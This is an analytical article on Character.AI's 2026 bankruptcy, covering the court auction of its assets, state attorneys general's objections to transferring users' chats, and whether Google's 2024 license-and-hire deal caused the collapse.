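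The two sides signed a full contract on November 16, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The buyer had two days to put down a $1 million deposit and until December 31 to complete the purchase. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to move to the buyer without further consent and finding that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale.

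These terms addressed the fear of litigation that had put off earlier buyers. They left injured users with a claim against a bankrupt company that would soon have only cash, which many other creditors also wanted.

### The auction

Bidders met on December 1. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner for the platform, with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. The company did not itemize the remaining $7 million or so, which probably consists largely of debts that the buyer will take on, as in the November contract.

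The runner-up, Immersive Holdings LLC, offered $22.5 million and some non-cash consideration. It became the backup bidder, entitled to buy the platform if the first sale falls through. Competition raised the cash price to almost two and a half times the opening offer.

Disney won its own assets for $20 million, the same amount it had offered at the start. That result fits the states' warning that few rivals could sensibly compete with Disney, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody else wanted a license to the code.

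The auction also helps explain why the company had found no buyer before the bankruptcy. A year's search had produced only one proposal. In court, after most of the staff had left, at least two bidders offered more than $22 million in cash for the platform. The main advantage of buying in court was protection from old claims, so their interest supports the company's account that legal risk had driven buyers away. But the price had also fallen, and a buyer unwilling to pay anything near the 2025 valuation of $1 billion might well take a chance at $32 million.

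The price was very low for a business of this size. The winning bid was worth about six months of sales at August's rate of $5.3 million a month. The cash came to about $2 for each of the platform's 12 million monthly users. The two winning bids together totaled just over $52 million, about 2% of the $2.5 billion valuation at which the company bought out its investors in 2024.

Part of the reason is that the buyer is taking on an app that loses money. The new owner will have fewer old legal bills and, at first, a much smaller payroll, but it must cut the app's running costs or earn more from each user. It will also have to hire people, since Disney now employs most of those who used to run the app.

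### What creditors might receive

After the sales, the company could have about $73–76 million left for creditors at the end of December, before the fees of the lawyers and bankers in the case. It had $59.4 million when it filed, Disney still owes $12.5 million, and Smirks and Pangs has bid $24.7 million in cash, for a total of about $97 million. If the company kept losing $8–9 million a month until the end of December, it would use up $21–24 million of that.

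Creditors such as Google might recover most or all of their money if the company's debts are near the bottom of the $50–100 million range, but they will recover less if the debts are near the top. The largest uncertainty is how the court will treat the claims of the states and of injured users, since nobody has yet set their value. The employees who own the company are unlikely to receive much, because a single large penalty could use up any money left for them.

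### The users' chats

The most contested asset in the sale was the record of users' chats. On October 14, two days after the petition, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice setting nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. One was that the buyer honor users' existing opt-outs from certain uses of their information, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

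The states also joined an objection by the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, and asked for a privacy ombudsman to examine the data before any sale, as Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*. A bankruptcy court can appoint an ombudsman to advise it when a company wants to sell personal information, especially if the sale might break the company's privacy promises.

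On November 5 the company filed a standard contract for bidders that contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Under that contract, investigations or objections by attorneys general would not count as a serious change in the business, which made it harder for a buyer to withdraw because of them. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed 11 days later went further on privacy, with formal statements by the company about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. But those statements would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules for the period afterward.

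In late November the coalition, by then 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the planned sale. The sale would affect more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which relays a press release by California's attorney general. The US total is well above the platform's 12 million monthly users worldwide, so a large part of the data must belong to people who had stopped using the app. Each chat is linked to a user's profile. The records also include internet addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

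Some of these conversations are extremely private. People had discussed their troubles with characters that posed as therapists and doctors, and some chats were sexual. The attorneys general argued that the company had told users it did not sell personal information. They wanted any buyer to be bound by the company's original privacy commitments and to face limits on sharing or reselling the chats.

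The company denied that it was selling data. In its December announcement, it said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and that user information had to move with it so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable defense, since a chat app that lost its users' conversations would be of little use to them. But it does not address the states' concern about what a later owner might do, because a buyer can change its plans or also fail.

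As a concession, the company also said it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any data associated with them, to Smirks and Pangs. If the company applies this fully, it will remove about a tenth of the US accounts from the sale. But it can only exclude the minors it knows about, and it may treat children who entered a false birthdate, which Kentucky alleged was easy to do, as adults. The announcement did not explain what would happen to the excluded data, which the company would still hold after selling its app.

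The company added that the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. A condition in a court order is much easier to enforce than a statement in a blog post, so the order's wording will matter more to users than the announcement. Under the November contract, the order must not impose obligations that the buyer had not accepted, so Smirks and Pangs might have grounds to withdraw if the judge adopts the states' conditions over the buyer's objection.

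### Approval still pending

As of December 6, neither sale was final. Shannon had planned to consider them on December 3 and 4, but the hearing moved to December 7 and 8. Both winners were stalking horse bidders, which limits the new objections anyone can raise now. In addition to the objections already filed, opponents can still challenge how the company ran the auction and any changes to the agreements since November.

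The company expects to complete both sales around December 31. That is two weeks after the original deadline in Disney's contract, so Disney has presumably agreed to wait. If Smirks and Pangs does not complete its purchase, the platform can go to Immersive Holdings.

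## How commentators connected the two events, and how well the argument holds

On October 13, 2026, the day after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, Siegler criticized a Reuters summary of the news for leaving out Google's $2.7 billion "hackquisition" in 2024, his word for a license-and-hire deal. He also criticized it for not mentioning that Disney had just hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer.

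Other outlets did bring up Google. Weizberg's *גוגל קנתה אותו במיליארדים, עכשיו החברה שלו פושטת רגל* (2026), in the Israeli business daily Globes, translates as "Google bought him for billions, now his company is going bankrupt." Most people tell the story roughly this way, although Shazeer had left Character.AI two years earlier and no longer worked at Google either. CBS News led instead with the company's own explanation, in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

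Siegler does more than put the two events side by side. He gives a reason why one would have led to the other.

### Siegler's argument

Siegler says Google made the deal mainly to hire Shazeer. Google also took several of his top people, which gutted Character.AI, and the company soon faced a series of lawsuits. Its technology became nearly worthless, as Disney's $20 million offer seemed to show. Google was left with a license of no value, and it also lost Shazeer when he moved to OpenAI. Siegler calls the result "a complete and total fail of a deal."

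He concedes that it would probably be unfair to say the deal caused the safety crises, because the problems began earlier. He adds only that losing its founders and best people could not have helped the company deal with those problems. Even that is uncertain, since the founders had launched the app quickly and their successors introduced most of the known safety measures.

"Gutted" is accurate for Character.AI's research, because the company stopped training its own models. It is less accurate for the business, since Google took only about a fifth of the staff and the app ran for another two years while revenue grew. The word better describes what Disney did shortly before the bankruptcy, when 66 of the 86 remaining employees went there.

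The argument is weakest on the license. Google licensed the models as they were in August 2024, so the company's later troubles could not reduce the value of what Google already had. The models lost value because better ones appeared, which would have happened even if Shazeer had stayed. Siegler himself had doubted that the license was worth much. In *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same* (August 2024), he asked what Google was really licensing for all that money and compared the license to "really, really expensive coffee."

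His reasoning works better for the technology Character.AI kept. If the company had kept Shazeer's team, it might have built newer models that a buyer would have wanted in 2026. Instead, it had old models and the code for adapting other companies' models.

Siegler also wrote, mistakenly, that Disney was getting actual intellectual property and "not just the 'non-exclusive' rights" that Google had received. Disney's license is non-exclusive too, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The mistake is understandable, because Siegler was writing from a summary that mentioned only a sale of "some of its assets", but he uses it to suggest that Disney got for $20 million what Google could not get for $2.7 billion.

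The deal also worked out well for some of those involved. The 2023 investors and Shazeer made large profits. Google got 22 months of Shazeer's work and may still be getting the work of others, since in January Fortune (2026) described De Freitas as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Some of the employees who stayed also did well. Siegler's 2024 post quotes a report by The Information that their unvested stock options, which they would earn by continuing to work there, would pay out at $88 a share until the end of July 2026. After that date, options would continue to vest but with no guaranteed payout. The payouts came from a fund set up with part of Google's payment.

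This guarantee weakens the claim that Google simply abandoned the company, because it gave existing staff a reason to stay for two years. It also makes the resignations more significant, since anyone who left early gave up a guaranteed payment unless their options had already vested. The guarantee ended about seven weeks before the company signed its agreement with Disney. The timing may be a coincidence, and people hired after the deal may never have had the guarantee, but longer-serving employees had less to lose by leaving in September than in June.

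### Explanations that do not need Google

Koebler describes the bankruptcy as one of the first collapses in an AI bubble that critics had long predicted. In his account, the company spent huge sums running its product, earned little from it, and then faced enormous legal fees because it had harmed its users. He also thinks the company made the app worse to save money, or "enshittifying" it in his words, and that this did not work.

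The figures support much of this, but the company made more progress than Koebler acknowledges. Between 2024 and 2026 it cut its compute spending by about half, and its revenue more than doubled in the year after it introduced advertising. The gap between revenue and costs narrowed greatly but did not close. The changes may have been among the reasons the app lost users.

Koebler's article goes further in its headline, "the Economics of AI Don't Work". According to Bot Mutiny, he argues that many AI companies have similar costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have survived them by repeatedly raising money, while Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising revenue. One bankruptcy is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Character.AI's users were unusually expensive to serve because they might chat for two hours a day without paying, and the company did not sell advertising until 2025. Its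 problem differs from that of a company that charges businesses for each use of its models.

PYMNTS makes a narrower claim about companion apps, where computing costs rise with every conversation. This fits Character.AI well.

Koebler's and Siegler's accounts are compatible on one point. A company that cannot cover its costs must keep raising money, and investors often back a startup because of its founders. If Shazeer could have kept raising money, his departure badly damaged the company, even though Google did not cause its financial losses.

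Harrison Dupré puts more weight on safety. She argues that the collapse would not have greatly surprised anyone who had followed the platform, since it was popular with children from the start and many of its chatbots were plainly unsuitable for them. When her publication tested chatbots that advertised expertise in suicide prevention, some romanticized suicide instead. These safety problems explain the lawsuits, which made buyers reluctant, but the company was losing money and looking for investors well before anyone sued.

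Harrison Dupré takes nearly the opposite view of the deal from Siegler and calls the $2.7 billion a lifeline. The deal was a lifeline, but a much smaller one, because less than a tenth of the money seems to have stayed with the company. Harrison Dupré also dates the founders' departure to September 2024 and places Garcia's lawsuit "weeks later", but Google had announced the move on August 2, almost three months before the suit.

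### The case for the deal

The best defense of the deal comes from people who commented in 2024. Perella, quoted by EM360Tech, argued that even a large startup could hardly afford to train leading models. On this view, the founders' research plan would have ended with or without Google, and the deal let the company keep its app and drop the research it could not afford.

Perella had an interest in saying so, since he had to persuade staff and users that the company had a future. But Goldman, who had no such interest, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the deal. She described large technology companies as a refuge for founders and employees of startups that could not pay for their own computing.

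Siegler's 2024 post makes much the same point, less sympathetically. He told readers they could guess which startup would be next by listening for one that is "burning too much money and has no real path to profits". If companies make these deals because they are already in trouble, their later trouble is weak evidence against the deals. Siegler does not address this in his 2026 article.

A defender of the deal would also have to admit that it kept the company going for about two years without making the app profitable, and that it left a small, employee-owned firm to answer for any harm the app had done to its users.

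### What each sum bought

Siegler's subtitle contrasts a $2.7 billion deal with a $20 million "fire sale". The two companies were buying very different things, and Siegler wrote seven weeks before the auction, when nobody had yet priced the app. The table adds the winning bid for the platform from Smirks and Pangs.

| | Google, $2.7 billion | Disney, $20 million | Smirks and Pangs, over $32 million |
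|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and research team | Hired as part of the deal | Had left in 2024 | Had left in 2024 |
| Venture investors' shares | Company bought them out with the money | None left to buy out | None left to buy out |
| Technology | Non-exclusive license to the 2024 models | Non-exclusive license to training and safety code | The company's AI models and nine patents |
| App, brand and user accounts | Not included | Not included | Included, except minors' accounts |
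| Protection from earlier legal claims | None | Requested from the court | Requested from the court |

Google's $2.7 billion and Disney's $20 million both paid for a non-exclusive license, but the licenses cover different technology and the payments have nothing else in common. Disney hired most of the staff, but it will pay their salaries separately from the $20 million.

Including the platform's sale makes the fall look less extreme. The two winning bids total about $52 million, so Google paid roughly 52 times what the two buyers will pay together. The comparison is still uneven because Google never bought the platform.

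It is fairer to compare the $52 million with the $2.5 billion valuation of the 2024 buyout, a fall of about 98%. Both figures include the app, but the 2024 figure also included Shazeer and his team, whom Google was about to hire. Nobody set a price for the company without them. In August 2025 the company tried to raise money at a valuation of more than $1 billion and failed, so its real value may already have been far lower.

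Some of the 98% fall therefore happened on the day the founders left, and the rest over the following two years as the company spent its cash and the lawsuits accumulated. The available prices are not enough to work out how large each part was. They also come from very different sales, since the buyers in 2026 knew that the seller was bankrupt.

### Sixteen years of compute

People who blame the deal sometimes imagine what Character.AI could have done with $2.7 billion. At the 2024 average compute cost of $13.8 million a month, that would have paid for slightly more than 16 years of compute. Even with staff to pay as well, the company would not have gone bankrupt in 2026.

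Nobody had offered Character.AI the $2.7 billion as an investment. Google paid to get Shazeer, along with a license and the rest of his team, and would not have paid the same amount for him to stay where he was. The investors wanted to sell their shares, and the deal let them. Investing $2.7 billion in a company worth $2.5 billion would also have given Google about 52% of the shares. That would have been a takeover, subject to the merger review that the license-and-hire deal avoided.

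Character.AI had tried and failed to raise a few hundred million dollars. At the 2024 rate, $300 million would have paid for about 22 months of compute. The company seems to have kept around $250 million of Google's money, enough for 18 months at the same rate. The deal therefore left it with nearly as much cash as the funding round would have, and it no longer had to pay for training new models, but it had lost the people who might have attracted the next round.

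The hardest part of the question is whether Shazeer could have raised that next round. He had failed to raise money at a valuation of more than $5 billion, but investors were still backing companies like his. Goldman notes that Mistral, a French developer of AI models, raised $645 million in June 2024, when it had only begun to earn modest revenue. Cohere, whose chief executive co-wrote the transformer paper with Shazeer, had just raised $500 million. At Character.AI's rate of spending, those sums would have paid for about four and three years of compute, respectively.

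Shazeer was at least as famous as the founders of Mistral or Cohere, so he might have been able to raise money if he had accepted a lower valuation. But those companies sold their models to businesses, while Character.AI had a large free audience and would soon face a lawsuit over a child's death. Anyone who invested in the summer of 2024 would have learned of that suit in October. By then, a company still training its own models would have needed even more money. Compute at the 2024 rate would have cost about $360 million from August 2024 to October 2026, nearly twice what the company had ever raised from venture investors.

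An outright purchase is a more realistic alternative. Siegler argued in 2024 that Google would have bought the company in a "normal" regulatory environment. Google could then have run the app on its own chips and sold advertising on it. It seems at least as likely that Google would have closed the app, since it had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot. Either way, no separate company would have been left to go bankrupt, and the families would have had claims against an owner that could easily pay.

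Siegler's 2026 claim holds up better if it is narrowed. The form of the deal explains why a small company with no outside investors still owned the app in 2026 and bore its losses and legal risks. It doesn't explain why the app lost money or why people sued.

### Weighing the causes

The cost of running the app is the most likely main cause of the bankruptcy. Under every chief executive, the company spent more on compute than it earned. Legal fees added to the losses, but even if compute and pay had been its only expenses, the cash it had when it filed would have run out in about 14 months.

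Litigation was probably the main obstacle to a rescue. A startup that loses money can survive if a richer company buys it, but legal risk seems to have deterred possible buyers until they could ask a court for protection from old claims. The lawsuits would almost certainly have been filed even without the deal, because the main case concerned events before it.

The loss of the founders is harder to assess. It ended the company's work on its own models, probably made investors less willing to put money in, and may have encouraged other employees to leave. But it also reduced costs, and the founders' replacements were better at earning money from the app. If Shazeer had stayed, the company would have had a better chance of raising money but would also have needed more of it. The evidence does not show which effect would have been larger, so it does not support Siegler's confidence that Google's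 hiring ruined the company.

Disney's hiring came too late to have caused the underlying trouble, as Siegler recognizes when he says the writing was already on the wall. By September 2026 Character.AI had been looking for a buyer for a year. But without Disney's prepayment it would have had about $52 million when it filed, enough to last roughly six more months at its usual rate of loss, until about April 2027. In that time it could have looked for a buyer for a working business with 86 employees.

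Losing most of its staff made a court sale of the company almost unavoidable and probably lowered the app's price. Disney's hiring therefore explains much about when and how the company failed, but very little about why it was failing.

### What happened to other companies left behind

If license-and-hire deals usually destroyed the companies left behind, Siegler's argument would be stronger. The record so far is short and mixed.

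Inflection, a chatbot startup, lost two of its co-founders and most of its 70 employees to Microsoft in March 2024. That was a far larger share of its staff than Character.AI lost, but Inflection survived by switching from consumers to business customers. By the end of that year, it had also stopped competing to build leading models. Perella made similar changes at Character.AI but kept the consumer app and its costs.

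Adept lost its co-founders to Amazon in June 2024. It dropped its work on general-purpose AI to focus on agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Much less is known about how Adept has done since, so its case is weak evidence for either side.

Windsurf, which Cognition bought after Google hired its leaders, had the best outcome. Cognition put Windsurf's recurring revenue at $82 million a year, or nearly $7 million a month, when Character.AI was making about $2.5 million a month. Windsurf sold software to businesses and faced no lawsuits over children's deaths. A buyer could therefore see what it would gain from the company without its leaders.

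Windsurf's case suggests that a company's condition when its founders leave matters more than their departure. Character.AI had a famous product but no profitable way to run it, and it faced legal risks that none of the other three companies shared. Cognition also moved to buy Windsurf within days, while Character.AI did not hire a bank to look for a buyer until a year after its founders left.

None of these companies continued as the independent business its founders had planned. Inflection and Adept shrank and changed direction, Windsurf became part of another startup, and Character.AI went bankrupt two years after its deal. Four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and all four companies chose a deal with a much larger company over remaining independent. A fair test would compare them with similar startups that were equally short of money but made no such deal. Nobody appears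 to have done this.

In August 2026, two months after Shazeer announced his departure, Google was pursuing another deal of this kind, worth $1.5 billion, for the technology and staff of Mechanize, a startup that builds virtual environments for training AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).
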